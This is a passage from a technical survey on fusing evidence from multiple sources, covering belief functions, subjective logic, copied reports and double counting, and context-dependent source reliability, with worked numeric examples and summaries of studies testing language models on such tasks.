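Every such opinion with nonzero uncertainty matches a Beta distribution, the standard description of an unknown frequency after observing some successes and failures. After r successes and s failures, the belief is r/(r + s + 2), the disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). Suppose the assistant is estimating how often a directory's listings are genuine, with a base rate of 0.5.

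| Listings checked | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability | After one more genuine listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 4 genuine, 4 false | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.545 |
| 400 genuine, 400 false | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.501 |

The probability is 0.5 in every row, but the uncertainty shows how far one more check would move it.

An assistant can discount a source's opinion according to its trust in that source, much as with the doctors. Suppose another model's opinion that the number is genuine has belief 0.8, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.1, and the assistant's trust in that model is 0.5. In the simplest version, the discounted opinion has belief 0.4, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.55. If one candidate number in a hundred is genuine, the probability that this one is genuine falls from 0.80 to 0.41. Discounting moves the probability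 toward the base rate, here 0.01, rather than toward 0.5.

Another version of discounting reduces the number of observations behind an opinion instead of reducing the belief directly. Eight successes and no failures give a belief of 0.8. Halving that belief gives 0.4, but halving the count to four successes gives 0.67. Both versions need a trust figure, which a system can learn from context.

When two sources have made separate observations, subjective logic can add up their counts. If one has seen eight successes and the other eight failures, each source's opinion has an uncertainty of 0.2. The combined opinion has an uncertainty of only 0.11, even though the sources contradict each other. Low uncertainty therefore doesn't mean that the sources agree, and a system that needs to detect conflict has to measure it separately.

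### Triplets for expert forecasts

Lohn applies belief and plausibility to forecasts of an AI catastrophe, where there is little data and experts disagree widely. In one study, a group concerned about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. A confidence triplet lists an expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance.

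Lohn gets a probability from a triplet by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. The 0.25 could therefore stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], a firm judgement that extinction is unlikely, or for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is almost pure ignorance. The two groups could even have the same belief in extinction, 0.0005, and disagree only about the strength of the case against it, but nobody asked them, so this is only a possibility. The conversion is debatable because, with a base rate of 0.5, subjective logic would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of 0.499, not 0.25.

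How an analyst fills in the triplets can matter more than which rule combines them. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the analyst assigns the remaining 85% and 80% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.32 in the catastrophe. If the analyst assigns them to "no catastrophe", it gives 0.042. If the analyst then also discounts both experts to 30% reliability, Dempster's rule gives 0.078 and Yager's gives 0.076.

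Lohn advises asking experts directly how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Lohn admits that the various rules can give strange results, and that people may estimate belief less accurately than probability because they have had less practice at it.

### Reliability and weight as separate numbers

A directory can have a good record while one particular entry is hard to read. In *Maximum Likelihood Evidential Reasoning* (2025), Yang and Xu present a framework called MAKER that gives the source and the individual report separate numbers. A source's weight is the probability that an answer is true when the source points to it, whatever the particular report. A report's reliability is its ability to lead to a correct conclusion. Their "weight" is thus closer to what people usually mean by a source's reliability.

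If the weight w is the same for every answer and the report's reliability is r, the report's trustworthiness is w/(w + 1 − r). For example, if a directory has a weight of 0.9 and its entry is clear, with a reliability of 0.9, the trustworthiness is 0.9. If the entry is garbled and its reliability is 0.5, the trustworthiness falls to 0.64.

The framework also separates ignorance due to incomplete data from ignorance due to distrust of the evidence. In Yang and Xu's simulated medical data, with weight and reliability both 0.9, a positive saliva test leads it to assign 0.56 to disease, 0.05 to no disease, 0.29 to "unknown" and 0.10 to distrust of the evidence. The 0.29 arises because some patients' records don't show whether they had the disease.

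In another of their examples, each juror's weight and reliability are both 0.5. Two independent guilty votes give guilt a support of 0.75, and the same calculation for nine votes gives 0.998. This is noisy-or again, so the votes must be independent. Yang and Xu's general rule includes a measure of dependence, which they calculate from cases where both sources reported. Dempster–Shafer theory also has a "cautious" rule for overlapping evidence.

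### Belief fusion inside a language model

*EviRank* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026, preprint) uses belief fusion to estimate how far to trust a language model's recommendations. The model ranks 20 films, groceries or games for a user. For each position in the ranking, the method extracts three signals from the model: how much better the item fits the user's history than the next item does, how concentrated the model's attention is, and how much its output probability changes between positions. The method uses subjective logic to turn each signal into belief and uncertainty, then combines the signals with a variant of Dempster's rule that gives less influence to the more uncertain ones. Finally, it adjusts the result for the position in the list.

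Yan and colleagues tested whether rankings with higher confidence were better, using a rank correlation that is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. With the model Qwen2.5, their method's correlation for the top five positions was 0.158 on films, against 0.148 for the best alternative. On groceries it was 0.266 against 0.232, and on games 0.313 against 0.214. With Llama3, their method was very slightly worse than the best alternative on both groceries and games. Using plain Dempster's rule, with all else unchanged, lowered the film score from 0.158 to 0.153, so the special treatment of uncertain signals added only 0.005.

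The theory fits this use loosely. All three signals come from one run of one model, so they are unlikely to be independent. The Beta formula also assumes that its inputs are counts of observations, which these signals aren't. The attention signal can't exceed 1 at any position, so the formula always assigns at least half the total mass to uncertainty, however clear the signal is. Yan and colleagues say that the scores aren't calibrated probabilities in the classical sense, so an assistant couldn't compare one with a threshold of 0.99.

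### What the extra numbers are good for

The support-line assistant still needs a single probability to compare with that threshold, but belief and plausibility show how much the decision depends on assumptions. After the first page, belief is 0.8 and plausibility is 1, so the probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × a, where a is the base rate. It reaches 0.99 only if the base rate is at least 0.95, so the assistant needs to know how common genuine numbers are or find more evidence. After the second source contradicts the first, belief is 0.5 and plausibility is 0.625, so no base rate would justify giving out the number. Belief and plausibility are both 1 for the tumour in Zadeh's example, and Lohn cautions that they don't always bound the probability once conflicting evidence has been combined.

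*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) interprets the mass on the empty set as the amount of contradiction between two sources. This mass is worth keeping because, when it is high, the assistant can withhold the combined confidence and look for another source before relying on it.

However, no single conflict threshold for raising an alarm works in every case. Two sources that both report a probability of 0.5, with nothing uncommitted, have a conflict of 0.5 even though they agree exactly. The amount of conflict also doesn't show which source is false. The conflict between the page and the source that contradicts it is 0.60 whichever of them is wrong, so choosing between them takes outside knowledge of their reliability. If every page the assistant finds lists the same false number, there may be no conflict at all.

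## What if several reports share one source?

Three web pages that list the same telephone number may be based on three separate checks, or they may all rely on one original source (an evidence root), such as a directory entry. Double counting means treating reports with the same root as independent, and it makes a system overconfident even if every source is honest.

Copying is common among news outlets. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-duplicates and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Of the 150 linked pairs they examined, 52 came from news agencies, 40 from sharing within a media group and 22 from syndication. Another 27 were false matches caused by boilerplate such as login pages.

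Even a moderate chance of copying makes a second report much weaker evidence. Suppose the second page copies the first with probability 0.3 and otherwise behaves like an independent page. If the first page lists a false number, the second lists it too with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.314. If the number is genuine, that probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.965. The second page's likelihood ratio is then 3.1 instead of 47.5, and the two pages together give a probability of 0.993 instead of 0.9996. If the chance of copying is 0.5, they give 0.989, and the assistant should withhold the number.

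### The effective number of reports

For numerical estimates, a simple formula gives the loss. Suppose k reports estimate the same quantity. Each has a normally distributed error with variance v, and the errors of any two reports have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains k terms of v and k(k − 1) terms of ρv. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

v × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k

The average of n independent reports has variance v/n. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent reports that would be just as precise:

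effective number = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent reports. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it never exceeds 2, however many reports there are. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand reports are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. The same expression appears in Satopää and colleagues' model of forecasters, with the fraction of shared knowledge in place of the correlation.

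Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives the ceiling from how such reports arise. Suppose several analysts read one memo to estimate a company's revenue. The memo's figure has an error with variance σ², and each analyst's reading adds an independent error with variance ν². Averaging m readings shrinks only the reading errors, so the average has variance σ² + ν²/m, which never falls below σ². The correlation between two readings is σ²/(σ² + ν²).

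If the memo's error and each analyst's reading error both have a standard deviation of 50, the average of ten readings of one memo has a variance of 2,750. The average from just two analysts with a separate memo each has a variance of 2,500. Adding readers of the same memo helps even less if they tend to make the same mistakes, as several copies of one AI model might. If their reading errors have correlation γ, the variance can't fall below σ² + γν², where σ² is the variance of the memo's error and ν² is the variance of each reading error.

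Wu applies a separate discount to documents with a common origin, multiplying each document's log-odds by 1/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Bara shows that the discount is exact in this model. It is only an approximation for yes-or-no reports.

### When a report adds nothing

Bara calls a new report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information to the reports already in hand. The name comes from Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a network creates many identities. For a question Θ, existing reports R and a new report Z, the definition is

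I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ, on average, for someone who already knows R. It doesn't depend on wording or authorship. A page that rewords a directory entry adds nothing to that entry, but a page with exactly the same sentence adds a lot if its author called the number to check.

Reports derived from fixed evidence can't contain more information about the question than the evidence does, however many there are. This is the data-processing inequality, I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E), where Θ is the answer to the question, E is the evidence and Y is everything derived from it. Later reports from the same root can still be worth keeping, because a second reader may find something in a long document that the first one missed.

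The inequality also assumes that no other information is added between the source and the report. A language model that paraphrases a page may correct it using knowledge from its training, and the training data is then a second root.

Satopää and colleagues' coin example showed that identical reports can call for different answers. Bara turns this into a theorem and calculates the unavoidable error. Suppose the prior is even and two reports, each correct with probability p, both say that a number is genuine. The probability that it is genuine is p if the second report is a copy of the first, and p²/[p² + (1 − p)²] if the two are independent. For p = 0.7, the best single answer without knowing which case applies is halfway between these probabilities, which is off by 0.072 in either case.

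So no rule can always tell copying from corroboration using the reports alone. But a system may still be able to make a good guess, because similar wording can be evidence of copying.

### Multiplying readers of one memo

Bara tested the theory with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue by combining three figures. The memos contained small errors, with a standard deviation of 50. Bara then merged the estimates and checked how often a 95% interval contained the true revenue.

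With one report per company, the interval contained the truth in 94.0% of 300 cases. With 32 reports from the same memo, this coverage was only 26.3% for a method that assumed the reports were independent. For a method that accounted for the shared memo, coverage stayed between 85.0% and 94.0%. In another test, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and raised the number of memos behind them from 1 to 16. The first method's coverage rose from 40.0% to 92.7%, which matched the second method's.

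Knowing the root wasn't quite enough, because the model often made the same mistake each time it read a memo. Its reading errors had a correlation of 0.72. With Bara's variance estimates, 32 readings of one memo are therefore worth only about 1.2 independent reports. Once the method allowed for this correlation, its coverage stayed between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara tried this correction only after the simpler method had fallen short, though the correlation came from a separate set of companies. The experiment used one model and one kind of document, so the 0.72 may not apply to other tasks.

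Many systems try to avoid double counting by merging reports with similar text. Bara tested one such method on sets of four reports, separately varying the number of source memos (one or four) and whether the reports' explanations were worded similarly or differently. Different wording raised the number of groups the method found by 1.43 on average. Using four memos instead of one raised it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even at the best similarity threshold, the method either merged at least 84.6% of the pairs it should have kept separate or split at least 84.6% of the pairs it should have merged.

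This result demonstrates the theorem but doesn't measure how much ordinary text reveals about its origin. A program had replaced each explanation with a template that contained nothing from the memo, so the text held no clues and the method couldn't have succeeded.

Metales and colleagues edited 200 real news articles the way newspapers edit agency copy, and their near-duplicate detector linked 92% of them to the originals. It detected none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A second test counts how many of the names in a report are missing from an earlier report on the same event. This test separated reworded copies from independent reports almost perfectly, but it identified only 17% of the naturally occurring reports that shared a source.

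Removing copies still helps. When Metales and colleagues planted false claims in real articles, the language model phi4 accepted at least 57% of the false claims that were copied. When it saw only one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9% of them, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points.

### Do language models notice shared sources?

If nobody removes the copies, the model that reads them has to account for the repetition. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, so that the models had almost no evidence besides the reports. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, the share rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance.

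The researchers then added a note that all three reports were reprints of one wire story. Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly changed their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted 64% when it saw one report without a note. Three copies of a story provide no more evidence than one, but no less either, so Gemini overcorrected for the double counting.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured how models respond to a repeated report, a second speaker and separate evidence. They tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios with conflicting reports. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the share of answers on one side by 2.0 percentage points, and having a second speaker pass on the same evidence changed it by 5.7. Giving the second speaker separate evidence changed it by 58.7. That is the right pattern, and separate evidence had an even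 larger effect on GPT-5.4, at 75.0 points.

But a model that tracks evidence roots in one setting may not do so in another. GPT-6 Sol's root effect was 42.3 points in this test but only 0.7 in a second test, which also varied the sources' track records and the quality of their evidence. Models also don't always use the differences they can identify between sources. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records had no effect on its final choices.

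Instructions can change this behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues added a general rule for weighing evidence to a structured summary of the facts, the root effect in Qwen3.5-9B rose from 36.2 to 58.2 points. A larger effect isn't necessarily better, though, because most of these scenarios have no single right answer.

People also double count information that reaches them by several routes. Many participants did this in experiments that the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann report in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Directing the participants' attention to the independent signals behind the reports changed their beliefs substantially.

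### Does it help to count each source once?

One remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this instruction in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using problems with a known correct probability.

Each problem has a hidden state, 0 or 1, with a prior probability of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 that it is 1. Two independent sources each read the state correctly with probability a. Each source then issues three reports of its reading, each flipped by mistake with probability e. Shao and colleagues chose a and e so that any single report is right 65% of the time, while the correlation δ between the correctness of two reports from one source varies from 0 to 1. Reports from one source share a label but err independently when δ is 0, and they are copies of each other when δ is 1.

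To find the exact answer, one calculates how probable the six reports are under each state, averaging over the possible readings of each source. Take a source whose three reports all say 1, with δ = 0.3, which makes a = 0.749 and e = 0.199. If the state is 1, the probability of those three reports is

a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³ = 0.387

If the state is 0, a and 1 − a swap and the result is 0.135. The likelihood ratio for the three reports sharing a source is 2.87, compared with 1.86 for one report and 6.41 for three independent ones. On the log-odds scale, the three reports are equivalent to 1.70 independent ones. The formula for normal errors would give 1.88.

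The exact answer also lets us measure each simple rule's error as the mean squared difference between the rule's probability and the exact one.

| Correlation δ | Worth of three agreeing reports | Error, counting every report in full | Error, counting only each source's first report | Error, counting each source's majority once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
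| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

Counting only the first report from each source is worse than counting every report when reports from the same source are weakly correlated, but better when they are strongly correlated. Taking the majority from each source is better than taking the first report at every correlation below 1, because the first report may disagree with most of the others.

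Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 of these problems to four models, with and without an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. The prompt included the prior, a, e and δ, which are enough to calculate the exact answer. The table shows how often the models' answers matched the rule when they were given the instruction, and how much the instruction changed their error.

| Model | Answers matching the rule at δ = 0 | Change in error at δ = 0 | Change in error at δ = 1 |
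|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 of 744 | +0.0440 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 of 744 | +0.0441 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 of 744 | +0.0295 | −0.0302 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 of 744 | −0.0140 | −0.0029 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already gave almost exactly the right probability without the instruction. Following it made them discard four of the six reports, although all six were independent evidence at δ = 0. The added error of 0.044 is about a third of the Brier score of 0.133 that a perfect answer would have on these problems.

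Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight. At δ = 1, it counted three copies of one report as 2.9 independent reports, so the instruction removed nearly all of its error. At δ = 0, it overcounted much less, and the instruction made its answers worse overall.

GPT-6 Luna had the opposite fault and stayed too close to the prior. It mostly failed to follow the instruction, and 164 of its 165 matches came from problems where the rule's answer was the prior. Its answers still improved somewhat at δ = 0, but at δ = 1 the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

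Builders therefore can't judge the instruction by whether the model follows it. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing the model's Brier scores with and without the instruction on questions with known answers. They also tried a gentler note, in which they told the models that copies add nothing and warned against both overcounting and undercounting. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it reduced Haiku's error at δ = 1 by only 0.0027, compared with 0.0302 for the stronger instruction.

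Shao and colleagues preregistered tests of the average across the four models, and their comparisons between individual models were descriptive. On average, the models adjusted to the degree of dependence among the reports, mainly because of Opus and Sol. Listing the reports under source headings had no detectable effect on how well the models adjusted.

Real assistants rarely know a, e and δ. When the researchers replaced these figures with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems, down from all 998. This drop is expected because the exact answer depends on the missing figures.

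Shao and colleagues cite a related result from *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026). There, statements about the reports' sources that warned of copies also reduced the influence of documents that weren't copied, by 0.04 to 0.12 log-odds.

### Combining evidence when the dependence is unknown

If nobody knows how reports are related, a system can use a rule that is safe under any correlation. Engineers do this with covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997 for merging estimates such as a vehicle's position. If two estimates have error covariance matrices A and B, the method assigns the combined estimate a covariance P given by

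P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the user usually chooses it to make P as small as possible. If the errors were independent, it would be right to add A⁻¹ and B⁻¹ in full. Because the weights sum to 1, the method never overstates the precision of the combined estimate, provided that neither input's precision was overstated. For normal distributions, the method is the same as a geometric pool.

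Suppose one sensor locates a vehicle with a variance of 1 from north to south and 4 from east to west, and another has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in each direction. If the sensors are independent, the correct figure is 0.8, so guarding against a shared source doubles the variance. When the sensors estimate a single quantity, the method keeps the more precise estimate and ignores the other.

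Thierry Denœux's cautious rule (2008) does something similar for belief functions. It breaks each source's masses into elementary pieces of evidence, each supporting one set of answers, and keeps only the strongest piece for each set. If two pages with trust of 0.8 and 0.75 support the number, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.95, while the cautious rule gives 0.8. Repeating a report therefore doesn't raise the belief, but an independent confirmation of equal strength doesn't raise it either. If the two pages contradict each other, their evidence supports different answers, so the cautious rule keeps both pieces and gives the same conflict of 0.60 as before.

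This caution can make the support-line assistant useless. If it always counts matching pages as one, its confidence stays at 0.979, and it never gives out the number, even if a hundred people have checked it independently.

A discount for overlap is a compromise, but it is easy to set too high. *Consensus Is Not Evidence* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, multiplies each report's weight by 1/(1 + λo), where o measures how much its sources overlap with those of other reports. Shao and colleagues adapted this to their problems with λ = 2. When three agreeing reports fully overlap, each then counts for one fifth, so together they are worth 0.6 of a report. Even exact copies should together count as one report. λ should be at most 1, because it takes the place of the correlation ρ in the formula for the effective number of reports, and a correlation can't exceed 1.

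Another approach is to estimate the dependence from the sources' past behaviour. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava (2009) developed a method that detects copying between databases mainly from their shared mistakes. Two accurate databases agree on true values whether or not one copies the other, but independent databases seldom make the same mistake, because there are many ways to be wrong.

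For example, suppose two directories each get 5% of their telephone numbers wrong, and each firm has 100 equally likely wrong numbers. Independent directories print the same wrong number for a given firm with probability 0.05²/100, or 0.000025. If one directory copies 80% of its entries from the other, the probability is about 0.04. A shared wrong number therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1,600 in favour of copying, while a shared correct number has a ratio of only 1.04.

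The method gives a source's vote less weight the more likely it is that the source copied. Because the wrong values aren't known in advance, it alternates between estimating the true values, the sources' accuracy and the copying until the estimates stop changing. This requires many entries shared between the sources, so it can't assess two unfamiliar pages that list one number each. Sources that independently make the same common mistake, such as printing a firm's sales line as its support line, can also look like copiers. And if copies of a false value dominate from the start, the method may accept that value as true and treat the shared error as evidence of accuracy.

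### Confidence after a debate

When AI models debate a question before answering, their answers become dependent because each model reads the other's reasoning. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, studied how much confidence the final answer deserves after such a debate. They tested 30 combinations of model pairs and benchmarks. The two models in each pair answered separately, read each other's reasoning once and answered again.

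In their main method, a model's second answer replaces its first only if the model's confidence has risen by more than a learned threshold. If the two models then agree, the method adds their log-odds. If they disagree, it takes the more confident model's answer and subtracts the other model's log-odds from that model's. The result is too confident, so the researchers multiply it by a discount w, which they fit on separate questions with known answers.

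The best discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. Two models that agree with 0.8 confidence each would have a combined confidence of 0.94 if they were independent, but the median discount lowers this to 0.86. The two models then count as 1.3 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 in the formula for the effective number.

The discount reduced the expected calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence came from the models' output probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models stated it themselves. It didn't change any answers and barely changed their ranking by confidence.

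A discount below 1 doesn't prove that the models double counted evidence, because the discount corrects overconfidence from any cause. The overconfidence could also come from the method favoring second answers with higher confidence, since a model can become more confident without being right more often. The same discount also applies to every question, whether or not the two models relied on the same fact. Elahi and colleagues tested only two models and one round of debate, so larger groups may need a different correction.

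Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Deliberative Illusion* that models lose relevant facts as they deliberate and that their positions become more alike. A system that recorded only the final agreement would then be more confident from less evidence, so it is safer to collect each model's answer and evidence before they deliberate.

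## How should a source's weight depend on context?

A company's website is an excellent source for the company's phone number but a poor one for the safety of its products. Suppose the website is right 98% of the time about contact details and 60% of the time about safety, whether the correct answer is yes or no. With a prior of 0.5, its statement that a phone number is genuine has a likelihood ratio of 49 and justifies a confidence of 0.98, while its statement that a product is safe has a ratio of only 1.5 and justifies a confidence of 0.60.

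If half the questions are of each kind and the assistant keeps a single reliability figure for the site, it believes both statements with confidence 0.79. It is perfectly calibrated overall, because 79% of the statements are right, but it is underconfident about telephone numbers and overconfident about safety. Its Brier score is 0.166, compared with 0.130 for an assistant that keeps a separate figure for each kind of question.

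The errors grow when several such sources agree. If two independent sites of this kind confirm a number, the confidence should be 0.9996, but the single figure gives 0.93, so the assistant withholds a number it should give. If three such independent sites report that a product is safe, the confidence should be only 0.77, but the single figure gives 0.98.

### Weighting measurements by their variance

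For sources that report quantities, the natural measure of reliability is the variance of their errors. Suppose a camera and a radar both estimate the distance to a car, with independent errors that average zero. If the camera gets weight w and the radar 1 − w, the variance of the weighted average is

w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂

where v₁ is the camera's variance and v₂ is the radar's. This is smallest when w = v₂/(v₁ + v₂), which makes each weight proportional to 1 divided by the source's variance. Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting.

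By day, the camera has a variance of 1 and the radar 4, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the camera reports 50 metres and the radar 55, the combined estimate is 51 metres, with a variance of 0.8. In fog, the camera's variance rises to 16 and the weights swap. The same two readings now give 54 metres, with a variance of 3.2.

| Camera's weight | Variance by day | Variance in fog |
|---|---|---|
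| 0.8 by day, 0.2 in fog | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Always 0.32 | 1.95 | 3.49 |
| Always 0.8 | 0.80 | 10.40 |

If fog and clear days are equally common, the camera's average variance is 8.5, which gives it a weight of 0.32. A system that always uses this weight reports a variance of 2.72 for every combined estimate. That is right on average, but too high on clear days and too low in fog, when overconfidence is most dangerous. Using the clear-day weight in fog is worse than ignoring the camera and relying on the radar alone, which has a variance of 4.

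A system can go further and predict the variance from the input, such as the contrast of the image. Its builders train a model on past measurements with known distances to minimise the average of

ln v(x) + e²/v(x)

where x is the input, v(x) is the predicted variance and e is the actual error. The second term penalises a variance that is too small for the errors, and the first stops the model from predicting a huge variance everywhere. For any given conditions, the minimum is where v(x) equals the mean squared error in those conditions.

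### Learning reliability without an answer key

Both calculations need a record of how often each source was right, but often there is none because nobody knows the true answers. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this case, which they applied to doctors who had given different assessments of the same patients. The method alternates between estimating the answers from the sources' reliabilities and estimating the reliabilities from those answers.

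Suppose three directories, A, B and C, each judge whether 20 telephone numbers are genuine. They all agree on 13. A disagrees with the other two on one number, B on two and C on four. A simple starting point is to treat the majority as correct, which makes A right on 19 of 20, B on 18 and C on 16.

The next step uses these reliabilities to reconsider each number. They correspond to odds of 19 for A, 9 for B and 4 for C. Assuming an even prior, the odds that A is right on the number where it disagrees with B and C are 19/(9 × 4), a probability of 0.35. The probability that the majority is right on that number therefore falls from 1 to 0.65. The majority's probability is 0.89 where B disagrees with the other two, 0.98 where C does, and 0.9985 where all three agree.

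The method then counts each directory's correct answers again, using these probabilities as fractions of an answer.

| Directory | Reliability from the majority | After one round | After the method settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.968 |
| B | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.874 |
| C | 0.800 | 0.776 | 0.767 |

Once the estimates settle, the method gives A a 0.57 probability of being right on the number where it disagrees with both B and C, so it overrules the majority. It can do this without an answer key because A agrees with B and with C more often than B and C agree with each other. The full method also estimates separate error rates for genuine and false numbers, and how common genuine numbers are.

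Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu took a similar approach to conflicting websites in 2008 and called the problem truth discovery. In their method, a site's trustworthiness is the average confidence of the facts it states, and a fact's confidence comes from a noisy-or over the sites that state it. If every site starts with a trustworthiness of 0.9, a fact stated by one site starts with a confidence of 0.9, and a fact stated by two sites starts with 0.99. The method then adjusts these figures, partly by lowering them because sites copy from each other.

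Both methods assume that errors are independent, and they can fail badly when they aren't. Suppose A is right about all 20 numbers, while B and C reprint the same list, which is wrong about eight. The majority answer always matches that list, so B and C start with a reliability of 20 out of 20, while A, the only accurate source, starts with 12 out of 20. Later rounds can't correct this, because B and C outweigh A on every number where they differ. The method needs some outside information, such as a few verified answers or a way to detect the copying.

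Even when these methods work, they normally give each source a single reliability estimate across all topics. Users can run them separately for each topic, but each run then has less data.

### Letting the question set the weights

Plain discounting moves a fixed share of a source's belief to "don't know". In 2008, David Mercier, Benjamin Quost and Thierry Denœux refined it with contextual discounting, in which the share depends on the true answer. This suits a source that rarely misses a genuine number but often lists false ones. Suppose the assistant considers a directory fully reliable when the number is genuine, but only 0.6 reliable when it is false. If the directory puts 0.8 on "genuine", 40% of that belief moves to "don't know", which leaves 0.48. If it puts 0.8 on "false", the whole 0.8 stays, because the directory is assumed not to mark genuine numbers as false. Plain discounting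 would have weakened both reports equally.

"Context" there means only the true answer, whereas a gating network uses the question itself as context. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced it in 1991 for combining neural networks, which they called experts. The gate assigns each expert a weight based on the input, and the weights sum to 1. During training, it learns which expert tends to do better on which inputs. Suppose the gate gives two experts equal weight on a question, and they assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct answer. The first expert's share of the credit is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, so training shifts the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 towards 0.75 and 0.25 for similar questions. The combined answer is still a weighted average, so it tends to be too cautious when the experts have independent evidence.

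*Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with a different measure of how much each expert matters. It uses a probabilistic circuit, a model of how the experts' answers and the correct answer vary together that can compute exact probabilities quickly. A small neural network adjusts the circuit based on the question. The circuit calculates the probability of each answer with all the experts' reports, then again with one expert's report removed. That expert's credibility is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two results, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The method rescales the credibility scores to sum to 1 and uses them as weights in an average.

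This score measures how much a source influences the answer, not whether the source is right. In the earlier example, the reports were 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01, and multiplying their odds gave 0.14. Removing the 0.01 raises the result to 0.94, while removing either 0.8 lowers it to 0.04. The confident dissenting source scores 2.04 and the others score 0.08 each, so the dissenting source gets 93% of the weight. A trained circuit can avoid this if it has learned that the dissenting source is unreliable on such questions, because that source's report then barely changes the answer. This protection comes from the labelled examples used to train the circuit.

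Tenali and colleagues tested the method on ten subjects, grouped into medicine, physics and computer science, from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The three experts were the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each given a different prompt. They averaged the results over three trials.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Medical expert alone | 55.40 |
| Physics expert alone | 60.29 |
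| Computer science expert alone | 62.13 |
| Random expert for each question | 62.62 |
| Noisy-or | 65.93 |
| Average with fixed weights | 66.54 |
| Average with context-dependent credibility | 66.54 |
| Expert in the question's own field | 67.16 |

The context-dependent average only tied with fixed weights. Tenali and colleagues write that their context-aware methods beat the static versions on every classification metric, but this isn't true in their own results. For example, giving the circuit the question as context lowered its precision from 67.49% to 66.09% when it predicted the answer directly. That version still had the lowest expected calibration error of all the methods.

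The test also left little room for context-dependent weights to improve the results. Always choosing the expert in the right field was only 4.5 percentage points better than choosing at random, and fixed weights already achieved most of that gain. The experts were three prompts for one model and probably share many errors, so a panel of truly different sources would be a better test.

### A track record or a show of confidence

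In *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) weight each source by its performance in similar past cases. They group past cases by their features. Whenever the combined answer to a past case was wrong, they credit the source that best supported the correct answer and penalise the sources that pulled the combined answer away from it. Each source's total of credits and penalties within a group becomes its weight for new cases of that kind.

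On 16 datasets from fields such as biology and medicine, with decision trees as the sources, the method averaged an F1 score of 85.78. Its average rank was better than those of eight other belief-fusion methods and three strong conventional classifiers. Removing the historical weights lowered the area under the ROC curve by 5.03%, more than removing any other component.

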